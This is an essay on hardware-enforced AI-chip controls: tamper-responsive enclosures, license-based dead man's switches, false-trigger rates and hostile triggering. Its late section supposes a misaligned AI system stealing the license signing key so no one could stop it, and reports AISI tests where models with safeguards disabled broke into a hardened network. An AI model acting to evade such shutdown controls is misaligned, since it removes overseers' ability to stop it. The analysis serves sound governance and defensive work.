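Batteries wear out, so some engineers have tried to do without them by using the enclosure to help generate the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny irregularities that make each enclosure unique, and a device can measure them and turn them into a secret number. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe a flexible envelope 0.3 millimeters thick that wraps around a circuit board. It works as follows:

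1. Two layers of the envelope each contain 16 copper conductors, which cross to form a grid. A circuit measures 128 differences in capacitance between points on the grid.
2. The device rounds these measurements and corrects small errors, which gives it the same key each time it starts.
3. It uses this key to decrypt its other keys. While the device is off, the first key exists nowhere except in the shape of the envelope.
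4. A hole 0.3 millimeters wide destroys two conductors. The next time the device starts, the measurements come out differently, and the key is wrong.

No sensor has to be powered during the attack, because the damage remains when the power returns. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) considers an attacker who makes a hole in the envelope, destroying part of the fingerprint, to reach inside and read the rest. The defense then depends on how much of the secret the hole destroys. Garb and colleagues' envelope contains at most an estimated 560 bits of randomness, and a 0.3-millimeter hole removes 80 of them.

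Heat makes this much harder. Warming a similar enclosure from 20°C to 60°C changed some measurements by as much as 1,500 units, more than 11 times the typical measurement noise of 129 units. The device has to correct for such changes, or it would lose its key on a warm day, but if it corrects too much, it would also correct for the changes caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues designed a code to tell the two kinds of change apart. In simulations based on their measurements, a 306-bit secret kept 100 bits of security against an attacker who drills, enough to make guessing infeasible.

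Deriving a key from the enclosure's fingerprint is a slow way to detect tampering while the chip is switched on. Measuring the whole enclosure takes 50 milliseconds, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key could take seconds, compared with about a millisecond for active sensors. During that time, the key is already in use inside the chip, and an attacker with fine probes might read it from the wiring. They would therefore add active sensors and arrange the wiring so that nobody could reach it without first destroying the fingerprint. The sensors would need a battery only if they also had to work while the chip was unplugged.

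Erasing an AI chip's key may not disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware or the settings that tune its circuits. But the firmware is the same on every chip of a model, so one unencrypted copy would work on all of them, and a single employee of the chipmaker could leak it. Settings tuned for each chip would be better because they might not work on another chip, but an attacker who learned the tuning procedure could work out new ones. Any design that only erases keys has the same weakness, wherever the keys come from.

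Erasing a chip's private key could still stop the chip indirectly. Without the key, the chip can no longer prove its identity by attestation, and a license authority could then refuse to renew its license. The chip would keep running until its current license expired, and it would stop then only if the license check still worked after the attacker had opened the enclosure.

### A kilowatt of heat and frequent repairs

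The 4769 draws at most about 23 watts. Nvidia's B200, a data-center AI chip, gives off up to 1,200 watts, about 50 times as much. The enclosure has to release all of that heat without creating an opening that an attacker could use.

Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the shell. It could sit between the chip and its cooling plate, but then it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. It could instead surround both the chip and its cooling hardware, but then the cooling air or liquid would normally have to pass through it. For air cooling, they suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. Radio sensors would measure the exact shape of the foam and detect a tool pushed through it. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the shell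 and transfer its heat to a second loop at the shell's wall, so that no liquid crossed the boundary.

An AI chip also heats up quickly when a large job starts and cools when it ends, which affects the tamper sensors. Their limits on the rate of temperature change would have to allow for these swings but still catch an attacker deliberately heating or freezing the chip. Keys derived from the enclosure would have to stay unchanged through the same swings every day.

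Repair is the other difficulty. The 4769 has no maintenance mode, and its owner replaces a broken one. AI hardware fails often enough that replacing it each time would be expensive. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, which is at most 363 hardware faults, or roughly one for every 2,400 days that a chip runs.

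The effect depends on how many chips share an enclosure. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 AI chips, so at Meta's rate it would have a hardware fault about every 33 days. Many faults need only a restart, but if one in ten permanently disabled a chip, a sealed rack would lose five or six chips in five years, or nearly 8% of its capacity. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would consider a 1–2% cost increase significant in normal circumstances, and a 5% increase significant if regulations required the hardware.

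Spare chips inside the enclosure would keep the rack running as others failed, much as spare memory does in a solid-state drive. This suits the NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches. It suits Google's AI chips less well, because they pass data to their neighbors in a grid and traffic has to go around a failed chip.

A rack-sized enclosure would be quicker to introduce because the chips inside would need little change, but it has more surface to defend, and an attacker who gets through it once gains access to all 72 chips. A chip-sized enclosure would waste less hardware when something failed, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and repairs microscopic circuits. Petrie and Aarne think it may be best to use both, because the outer enclosure would make it harder to bring such equipment close to the inner one.

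### Keeping the response out of anyone's reach

In the FlexHEG design, the processor that checks compliance with the rules receives firmware updates and communicates with the outside world. Someone who found a flaw in it, or who controlled the updates, might be able to give it new instructions, so Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from that processor.

The tamper circuits need their own power and logic, and no connection through which the processor could send them a command or change their limits, so placing the circuits in different corners is not enough. The 4769 treats an attempt to reconfigure its tamper controller as an attack and erases its keys. This separation also prevents designers from correcting badly chosen limits once the chips are in use.

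The tamper circuits can still send information out. When the aim is to protect data, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly transmit an "all OK" signal, so that people know to investigate if the signal stops. Because this signal is one-way, it would not let anyone disable the chip remotely.

IBM did not go as far as the FlexHEG proposal. In a later policy for the 4769, IBM (2023) states that only the module's hardware can trigger the erasure that follows tampering, without involving the main firmware. Yet the same policy lists a "software-induced tamper" command, which deliberately sets off the tamper response and leaves the module useless. Only IBM can authorize the command, and each command works on a single card. IBM's staff could sign it from anywhere, but it has to reach the card through its host server, so an uncooperative owner could block it. Even so, the leading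 commercial example of an automatic tamper response also has a deliberate off switch, and buyers of AI chips would want proof that theirs had no such command.

Without a remote trigger, the tamper response works as a punishment only for interfering with the hardware. An owner who trained a forbidden model without touching the enclosure would not set it off, so punishing that owner would require refusing a license. The tamper response supports that refusal because an owner who tries to remove the license check risks disabling the chip.

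## How often working chips would be disabled by mistake

A false trigger occurs when a fault, an accident or an outage disables a chip that nobody has tampered with. For example, a careless technician can set off the same response as an attacker. Nobody has yet run large numbers of AI chips with a tamper response or a license check, so the rate of false triggers is unknown. The closest evidence comes from security modules, whose makers have to warn customers about accidental triggers, and from online services that stopped because a certificate expired or a server failed.

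### Accidents with security modules

An accident, such as exposure to extreme temperatures, can ruin IBM's 4769 module as permanently as an attack. IBM tells customers to keep the module between 5°C and 40°C in use, between 1°C and 60°C in storage, and between −34°C and 60°C during shipping. The module erases its keys below −38°C or above 90°C, so the shipping range leaves a margin of 30°C on the hot side but only 4°C on the cold side. IBM warns about aircraft cargo holds and parked vehicles, and recommends shipping the module with bags of gel that even out the temperature.

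Technicians can also disable a module by mistake when they change its batteries. They have to connect the card to USB power, check for a green light, and only then remove the old cells. If the cable comes loose before the new cells are in, the module loses its keys and never works again. If technicians changed the batteries in 100,000 such devices and made this mistake once in every 1,000 changes, they would ruin 100 devices.

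Static electricity can also trigger security features by mistake. The Luna card, a security module from the French company Thales, has two pairs of exposed pins for optional switches. One switch erases the card and the other signals that somebody has opened the computer's case. In *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment*, Thales warns that a static discharge, a metal surface or a loose wire can set off either input. It strongly recommends that customers who don't use the erase input disable it, and since 2026 it has covered the pins with silicone and plastic plugs.

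Thales also leaves the harshest response to tampering switched off. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, a Luna card halts by default if it senses an open case, its own removal from the computer, or an abnormal temperature or voltage, and stays halted until a security officer clears the alarm. Customers can choose to have the card erase its contents instead. A dead or missing battery erases the contents whatever the customer has chosen, but the card itself survives, and the customer can restore the contents from a backup.

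These defaults suggest that buyers tolerate few false triggers. Although people buy security modules to keep keys secret, Thales apparently expects most of them to prefer a halt to an automatic erasure. The owner of an AI chip would have more to lose, because no backup can restore a burned-out processor. Some buyers accept that risk, since IBM sells a module that fails permanently. But IBM aims it partly at the payment industry, where card companies increasingly enforce security standards, as Smith, Arnold and Kisley (2021) explain in *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7*. Designers of AI chips could not let owners choose the response, as Thales does, because a dishonest owner would turn it off before tampering.

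Careful design can prevent some accidental shutdowns. The American company Entrust states in *Physical Security* that vibration, or replacing a fan tray or power supply, does not trigger tamper detection on its nShield Connect, a security module in its own server case. AI servers would need similar allowances for routine repairs. But on some of its cards, Entrust treats a failed sensor as tampering. This makes sense when the aim is to protect secrets, because an attacker might have broken the sensor, but each added sensor could then shut down a working device by failing.

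### When a license fails to arrive

An honest owner's chips will stop if anything between the authority's signing key and the chips fails for longer than their remaining allowance. This can happen simply because someone forgot to renew a certificate. Many devices and online services prove their identity with certificates, which are signed files that tie a public key to its owner until a fixed expiry date.

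Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which stream video and music, relied on a certificate that was valid from March 12, 2015 to March 9, 2025. When it expired, devices failed around the world, as Cyber Security News reported. Google was sending out a repair by March 14, according to 9to5Google's *Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can't Cast in 'Untrusted' outage* (2025). Owners who had tried a factory reset also needed a new version of Google's app, which was not widely available until March 19. The outage lasted about five days at best and up to ten for some owners. Devices had to stay online to receive the repair, according to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch*. AI chips in an air-gapped data center could not receive a repair this way.

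Microsoft may have made a similar mistake on August 31, 2026, when customers lost access to email in Microsoft 365, its package of office services. *EX1464935* (Born's Tech and Windows World, 2026) quotes an error message about an expired internal certificate. Microsoft itself described the cause as a problem with a core authentication configuration, according to *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (Inside IT, 2026).

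An authority can also withdraw approvals because of its own error. In October 2026, GoDaddy, which issues certificates for websites, revoked more than 400,000 of them over a compliance problem. In a notice included in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), one affected software company said that nobody had compromised its certificate. A license authority that found a flaw in its own paperwork might refuse licenses to thousands of honest owners at once.

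A chip could also wrongly reject a license with an expiry date if its clock was wrong. Petrie's designs avoid this problem by counting cycles or operations, but an authority might add expiry dates to stop owners from stockpiling licenses. A few minutes of drift would hardly matter to a weekly license. A clock that jumped ahead by a year, perhaps after its battery failed, would make every license look expired. Smith and colleagues tell users of IBM's module to set its clock properly because the module uses it to work out when certificates expire. The owner of an AI chip could not be allowed to set its clock, because a dishonest owner would turn it back. An honest owner with a faulty clock would have to ask the authority for a signed correction.

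If the authority accidentally destroyed every copy of its private key, no chip could get another license. Petrie's design permanently wires the matching public key into each chip, so nobody could switch the chips to a new key. Petrie therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

The security blocks could also break, and a single faulty block among a chip's 10,000 could spoil its results. To keep such faults below 0.1% of chips a year, each block would have to fail less than once in ten million years. Every part of a modern processor has to be about that reliable. The blocks take up about 0.5% of the chip, so they might increase its ordinary hardware faults by a similarly small share. Petrie argues that chipmakers can manage the risk with the methods they already use for other components. A shared design error is more worrying, because it could stop every chip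 of the same model at once.

### Restarting a whole data center

The blocks in Petrie's 2025 design lose their allowances when the power goes off, so after a power cut every chip in a data center needs new licenses before it can work. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to give owners time to restore a broken connection to the authority, but a power cut erases whatever time was left on them. If a storm brings down both the power lines and the network, the chips will stay disabled after the power returns until someone delivers licenses by another route. Petrie suggests using satellite links or physically transporting storage devices.

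Restarting a cluster of 100,000 chips would also require the authority to issue as many signatures at once as it normally issues to that cluster in a day. This would take a full day if the authority's computers could sign only at the normal daily rate, or about 2.4 hours if they had ten times that capacity. The firmware design is less exposed to this delay because a chip can start from a spare license in its memory, except in the version that needs a new request after every restart.

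A brief electrical disturbance might cause the same rush. Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense an attempt to cause errors with voltage or a laser. If an ordinary fault in a data center's power supply triggered these detectors, thousands of chips could lose their allowances at once, though the loss would be reversible.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has shown how a mass renewal can go wrong. Its management system holds a short lease on each server, which it has to renew every few minutes before it can start new jobs there. On the night of October 19, 2025, a database failure in northern Virginia interrupted the renewals, and leases began to run out. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what followed:

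1. The database recovered after 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the system tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers.
2. It worked so slowly under this load that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt went back into the queue.
3. Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.
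4. All the leases were back about three hours after the database had recovered.

Jobs already running continued because AWS's servers do not halt when a lease lapses, whereas AI chips with a dead man's switch would have halted. A license authority would need to rehearse a mass restart and decide in advance which owners, such as hospitals, should receive licenses first.

### Three illustrative calculations

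These calculations use invented rates, because nobody has measured them for AI chips.

If 0.1% of chips have a false trigger each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, or one about every 3.7 days. Over five years, it would lose about 0.5% of its chips. Ordinary hardware faults are far more common. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the same cluster would have about 37 a day. But many of those faults need only a restart, while a destructive tamper response permanently ruins the chip.

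The loss would be much greater if chips shared an enclosure and any one of them could disable the rest. In a rack of 72 chips, a 0.1% annual rate per chip would disable about 7% of racks each year and 30% within five years.

An average failure rate can also hide the risk of many chips failing at once. For 100,000 chips, an annual rate of 0.1% might mean that 100 chips fail separately each year, or that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a cooling failure that sets off the temperature sensors on all of them. The expected loss is the same, but an owner can plan for separate failures by keeping spares. Laboratory tests of individual chips would not reveal the risk of a shared failure.

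**A million chips and ten attacks.** Suppose that attackers open ten chips in a year and the sensors detect nine of these attacks. If the false-trigger rate is 0.01%, another 100 chips disable themselves for no good reason. Only nine of the 109 triggers, or about 8%, are real. The share depends heavily on the false-trigger rate:

| False triggers per chip per year | False triggers among a million chips | Share of all triggers that are real attacks |
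|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 90% |

If attacks were rare, even a very reliable sensor would mostly disable chips belonging to innocent owners, so a treaty body could not treat a dead chip as proof of cheating. Several dead chips in one building would be more suspicious, since an attacker would probably need to practice on more than one, but a cooling failure would produce the same pattern.

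If chips have weekly licenses that expire evenly through the week, and each chip renews only when its license runs out, a one-day failure of the license service would stop about 14% of them by the end of the day. Because the chips would stop gradually, the owner would lose about 7% of that day's computing if every chip worked independently. A training run that needs all its chips could stop as soon as the first license expired, so its owner might prefer to have all the licenses expire together at a convenient time.

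Outages of this length do happen. Microsoft 365 email was down for almost 24 hours on November 12 and 13, 2026 (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026), and the failure affected 74 countries (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) attributed it to a hidden software defect that appeared only when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided.

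### What the remedies cost in security

Early renewal is the simplest protection against outages. If chips renew a day before their licenses run out, a one-day outage stops none of them. But an owner who loses the authority's approval just after renewing can keep running the chips for an extra day. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a day, so renewing three days early would give their owner enough extra time to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

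If the chip runs at full speed during a grace period after expiry, the grace period helps a dishonest owner as much as an equally long extension of the licence, because the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal to renew. Slowing the chip during the grace period is safer. At 20% of normal speed, a week's grace would give a dishonest owner only 1.4 days' worth of normal computing and would still let an honest owner continue the most urgent work.

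Giving chips a small allowance of computing every time they start would let a data center recover from a power cut by itself, but an owner without a license could then restart the chips again and again. If each start allowed 20 minutes of computing and a restart took five minutes, the chips would still deliver 80% of their normal output. Designers could limit this abuse by recording each free start in antifuses. Twenty free starts of one day each would cover many power cuts, but would also allow up to 20 days of unlicensed use over a chip's life.

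Having several bodies that can sign licenses would make outages rarer if only some of them had to sign. Petrie suggests requiring a group of signers to cooperate, mainly so that stealing one key is not enough to forge a license. Suppose each of five signers is out of action one day in 1,000, independently of the others. If all five must sign, licensing stops on about five days in 1,000. If any three are enough, it stops on about one day in 100 million, but a thief needs only three keys instead of five. The benefit would be smaller if all the signers used the same software, because one defect could stop them all.

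A license authority could guard against mass refusals by preventing its software from refusing more than, say, 1% of renewals in a day until a person has reviewed the cases. AWS plans a similar change after its outage, limiting how much capacity an automatic health check can remove from service. The limit on refusals would delay action against a very large owner and bring back the human decision that a self-enforcing sanction is supposed to avoid. A tamper response inside a sealed enclosure can't be limited this way, because each chip acts without information about the others.

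Requiring two sensors to agree would sharply reduce false alarms. In the example with a million chips, suppose each sensor has an annual false-trigger rate of 0.01% and detects 90% of attacks. If their errors were unrelated, both would give a false alarm in the same year on only about one chip per century. Requiring both to trigger would detect an average of 8.1 of the ten attacks, compared with nine for a single sensor. With three sensors, requiring any two to trigger would raise the average to 9.7.

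Sensor errors are probably correlated in practice. Heat or a power fault can affect every sensor at once, and a skilled attacker chooses which sensors to silence. If a chip has two sensors and both must detect tampering to disable it, the attacker has to defeat only one. If two out of three must agree, the attacker has to defeat two, and if any of the three can act alone, the attacker has to defeat them all. Petrie and Aarne's proposal to let each sensor act independently is therefore harder to attack, but it would also disable more honest owners' chips by mistake.

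A mistaken halt does much less harm if it can be reversed. Entrust lets a customer restart a module after finding a harmless cause for the alarm, though customers who cannot find the cause have to destroy the module or return it to the company. However, an attacker who sets off the alarm still has an intact chip and can try again. Designers could reserve destruction for signs that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as a hole in the mesh, and respond to heat or unsteady voltage with a halt, but attackers would then favor methods that cause only a halt.

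Replacing chips destroyed by false triggers would compensate honest owners. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year, the manufacturer or the authority would have to supply 100 new chips annually for every 100,000 in use. But if they replaced every dead chip without question, attackers could practice tampering with chips and get new ones for free. Owners would therefore have to return the dead chips so that someone could examine them for tampering.

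An appeal would depend on that examination. An AI chip that had only erased its keys could still run diagnostic programs, as IBM's modules do, and a drill hole or a cut wire would be visible under a microscope. Nanothermite might burn away the evidence, so designers who chose it would need to store the sensor readings where the heat could not reach them. An appeal would come too late to save the chip, but it could stop the authority from also refusing licenses for the owner's other chips. Owners of smuggled chips would probably not appeal, because they would have to explain where the chips came from.

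## How an attacker or a license authority could misuse the switch

Anyone who gains control of the switch could use it against owners who have broken no rule. This is hostile triggering, and it could do more damage than an accident because somebody chooses the victim and the moment. Petrie makes preventing it a security goal of the 2025 design, alongside preventing unlicensed use. There are five main routes, and each calls for a different kind of access:

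| Route | Who could take it | Which chips would stop | Could anyone restart them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the signing key | A hostile state or a group of insiders that can reach every copy | Every chip that needs licenses signed with that key | Not if the matching public key is a permanent part of the chip |
| Blocking license delivery | Criminals who can overload the authority's servers, or a government that controls the network | Those in one data center, region or country | Yes, once licenses arrive by another route |
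| Taking over firmware updates | A thief with the key that signs updates, or a government that puts pressure on the chipmaker | Every chip that installs the false update | Perhaps, if the chip still accepts a corrected update |
| Setting off tamper sensors | An employee, a saboteur or a hacker who controls the cooling | Usually those in one building or shipment | Not if the response destroys the chip |
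| Refusing licenses | The authority, or a government that controls it | Those of any owner it chooses | Yes, if the authority relents |

### Stolen keys and destroyed keys

A thief who copies the authority's private key can license any chip that accepts that key. Smuggled chips could then run indefinitely, which would defeat the sanction. But the thief could not use the key to stop other people's chips, because a license only adds to a chip's allowance.

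If every copy of the private key were destroyed, every chip would halt when its allowance ran out. Nobody could ever restart chips built to Petrie's 2025 design, because the matching public key is wired into them. If a million of these chips had cost $30,000 each, their owners would lose $30 billion worth of hardware.

An owner of smuggled chips would want to steal the key but not destroy it. A state that didn't depend on the chips might prefer to destroy it. An extortionist might destroy all but one copy and demand payment for the last. If licenses lasted a week and their expiry dates were spread evenly, some chips would stop on the first day and the rest within a week, so the victims would have little time to negotiate.

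There may be an exception to the rule that a stolen key cannot stop chips. Under the firmware design, a chip accepts a license only if its serial number is higher than those of earlier licenses. A thief could sign a license with the highest possible serial number and insert it into the delivery system. The chip would accept it and then reject every later genuine license. Designers could prevent this by making chips reject serial numbers that jump too far ahead.

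### Attacks on deliveries, updates and sensors

Blocking license deliveries takes less skill than getting access to a well-guarded key, but the blockade has to outlast the chips' remaining allowance. With Petrie's security blocks, an attacker who can also cut the power doesn't have to wait, because a brief outage during the blockade would erase the remaining allowances and stop every chip in the building.

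Firmware updates are riskier than licenses because they can change what a chip does. FlexHEG chips stop if they miss a regular update, so whoever controls the updates could disable the chips by withholding them. Someone with the key that signs updates could act faster by sending a rule that blocks all work. For honest owners, the theft of this key would be worse than the theft of a license key. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would control the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a minimum number that have to agree).

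An attacker inside the supply chain could add a hidden switch during design or manufacture. Petrie would have auditors check the final design, then take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker altered only the 1,000 chips meant for one customer, out of a million, auditors would have to take apart about 3,000 to have the same chance.

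The FlexHEG design has no remote trigger for the tamper response, but a saboteur in the building could set it off by damaging the mesh. The saboteur could also smash the machines, but triggering the tamper response is quicker and may lead inspectors who find a row of self-destroyed chips to conclude that the owner was cheating.

If the tamper circuits treat extreme heat as an attack, as those in IBM's 4769 do, a hacker could set them off remotely by shutting down the cooling pumps. That might destroy chips that would otherwise have slowed down or switched off until they cooled. This is another reason to respond to heat with a reversible halt.

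### Refusal by a legitimate authority

Cryptography cannot stop an authority from refusing licenses for bad reasons. A government could disable the chips of a company that had criticized it, or those of foreign customers during a trade dispute. Even without refusing a license, it could make a data center useless for commercial work by repeatedly issuing licenses a few days late.

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over computing to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. They also note that chipmakers could use remote enforcement to impose their own terms of service. A company might then lose the use of its chips over an ordinary commercial dispute.

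Petrie treats the authority's decisions as outside the scope of the chip design, so protection against abuse has to come from law and institutions. A statute could require written reasons for each refusal and give owners a right of appeal. If licenses continued during an appeal, honest owners could keep using their chips, but dishonest owners would appeal every refusal to delay the shutdown. A fast decision by an independent judge would shorten that delay.

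### A warning from 2024 and what AI attackers can do now

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues warned that malicious actors "or even misaligned autonomous AI systems" (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) could manipulate a disabling mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure. Such a shutdown could cause large financial losses or endanger human life, so they would consider remote enforcement only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and only for a narrow set of uses.

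A misaligned system that ran on licensed chips would probably not destroy the signing key, because it would stop along with everything else that ran on them. It would have more reason to steal the key, so that nobody could stop it by withholding licenses. Destroying the key would make sense only if the system could run on other chips and wanted to disable its opponents' chips.

AI systems have since become much better at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help on every attempt they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

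*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), it was told only to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's main administrator account. The models ran experiments on the defenses and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

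The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to notice the attack and respond.
- Some Windows protections were off, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation.
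- The software lacked security fixes released from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network.

Zorz also reports AISI's caveat that few organizations have a small network entirely on their own premises, with no cloud services. A license authority might have that kind of network, which would make the result more relevant to it than to most companies. It would also have staff watching for intruders around the clock, and the test provides little evidence of how the models would cope with that monitoring.

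Other evidence suggests that the best-protected targets are still difficult to attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited a new weakness. After the Zero Energy result, however, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concluded that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

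Petrie recommends that a license authority keep its keys in certified security modules, so that someone who broke into its network could not simply copy them. An intruder with full control of the surrounding computers might still instruct a module to sign false licenses or delete its copy of the key. The intruder could also remove a rival from the list of approved owners, and the authority's own software would then refuse that rival's licenses. Backups in locked vaults with no network connection would survive these attacks. A purely online attack would therefore most likely cause an outage of days or weeks, with permanent loss only if insiders or burglars also reached the vaults.

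### Spreading the keys

Extra backups of the authority's key protect it against destruction but make it easier to steal. Suppose the authority keeps a complete copy at each of five sites, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into each site, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying all five copies, but a 41% chance of stealing at least one. Encrypting the backups, as Petrie suggests, makes a stolen copy useless without a second key, but the authority then has to protect the second key against both theft and loss.

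Separate keys for different batches of chips limit the harm from a single theft or loss. With 100 keys for a million chips, each key would control 10,000. Petrie's main aim is to prevent unlicensed use of 10,000 chips or more, so one stolen key could still allow a serious violation if a smuggler owned a whole batch. If chipmakers mixed the batches before selling the chips, on average a stolen key would work on only about 100 of a smuggler's 10,000 chips, and an honest owner would lose only about 1% of a cluster if somebody destroyed one key. The authority would also have to store the keys in different places so that one theft or accident couldn't affect all of them.

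Licenses that last for days give the authority time to recover from an attack, but they don't help if the key is permanently lost.

### More signers, more vetoes

Requiring several parties to sign each license makes theft and abuse harder. Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as signers. They compare this requirement to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorized person to unlock a weapon. The comparison is imperfect because locked chips, unlike locked weapons, cause harm by stopping everything that depends on them.

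The weakness of shared signing is that each necessary signer gains a veto. Sastry and colleagues note that it could spread power more widely or "concentrate enormous power" in everyone who can say no. Suppose there are five signers:

| Signatures needed for a license | Keys a thief must steal to forge one | Signers who must refuse, or lose their keys, to stop all licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
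| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so each additional signer needed for a forgery means one fewer is needed for a shutdown. Requiring three signatures protects equally against both. More signers would improve both figures (to five each, with nine signers and five required signatures), but only if the signers were independent. Three allied governments might vote together, and one software flaw might expose all their keys.

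Under a treaty between two rival states, if either state can license chips alone, neither can restrain the other, but if both have to sign, each can stop the other's chips at any time. A state with a secret stock of unlicensed chips could refuse to sign any licenses and suffer much less than its rival. Adding a neutral third signer and requiring any two of the three signatures would remove the individual vetoes, but the neutral party would decide every dispute. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would easily find a party they all trusted with that authority.

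Signers also need information to decide sensibly. Sastry and colleagues warn that if signers approve individual training runs, the details may include commercial secrets. They suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a run stays below a computing limit.

### Making it harder to single out an owner

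An authority that does not know whose chips it is licensing cannot easily persecute one owner. Petrie's random nonces do not identify a chip, so the authority could in principle sign licenses without knowing who asked for them. It could still require proof that the chips were in an approved place. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that stop unless they can confirm they are near trusted landmarks. Designers could make this check anonymous with a type of digital signature that proves a chip belongs to an approved group without revealing which chip it is.

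Anonymity makes the switch harder to abuse, but it also weakens the sanction. The authority could refuse to license chips in a forbidden country, but it could not punish a particular company for breaking the rules in a permitted one. The landmarks would also be new targets, because disabling them could stop every chip that relied on them.

A guaranteed baseline of use would limit the harm from most wrongful refusals, since owners could continue their approved work. It is hard to combine with Petrie's embedded blocks, because a block that runs out of allowance stops routing data for every program, including a hospital's. A baseline is easier in the FlexHEG design, where the monitoring processor can tell programs apart, but firmware updates would have to be unable to change it, or a false update could delete it.

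### What smart meters can teach about mass disabling

Electricity suppliers already have remote off switches in many homes. In 2010, Anderson and Fuloria warned in *Who Controls the off Switch?* that the world's utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with these switches. The utilities mainly wanted to move customers who had not paid onto prepaid tariffs, but a hostile government could use the switches in a cyberattack.

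Britain limits how many important commands a supplier can send to meters. The December 2015 version of its Smart Energy Code requires suppliers and other users to set thresholds for the total number of "Critical Commands" they send, according to a Smart Energy Code Company document. The central communications company, known as the DCC, checks the traffic against thresholds that it or the users have set. If commands exceed a threshold, the DCC quarantines them instead of passing them to the meters, according to another Smart Energy Code Company document. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* also provide for lower warning thresholds, which only trigger a notice. A hacker who took over a supplier's computers could therefore disconnect some homes but should not be able to disconnect all its customers at once.

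This protection works because a meter stays on until it receives a command. A chip with a dead man's switch stops when it receives no renewal, so there is no command to quarantine. A daily limit on refused renewals would restrain the authority's own software, but it would not help if somebody destroyed the signing key or cut the network.

The British approach would suit firmware updates better. Chips could accept an update only if a separate body had also signed it. That body could release the update to 1% of chips first, then wait a few days before releasing it to the rest. A malicious update would then stop 10,000 chips out of a million before anyone noticed, but urgent security fixes would also be delayed.

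Delay could also protect the electricity supply. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), a study of attacks on remotely controlled meters, describes a concern that attackers could switch many meters off and on to disturb the power grid's frequency. A similar problem could arise if a million AI chips stopped in the same second. At 1,200 watts each, they would have been using 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Giving chips slightly different allowances would spread the halts over hours.

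### What a mass shutdown would hit

A mass shutdown would affect many people who are not involved in developing advanced AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the proposed Chip Security Act, points out that American companies sell the same chips to domestic customers, allied countries and the foreign buyers that worry Congress. It warns that a kill switch could endanger lives if the chips were used in health care, safety products or critical infrastructure and those systems had no backup. Nvidia has publicly made a similar argument.

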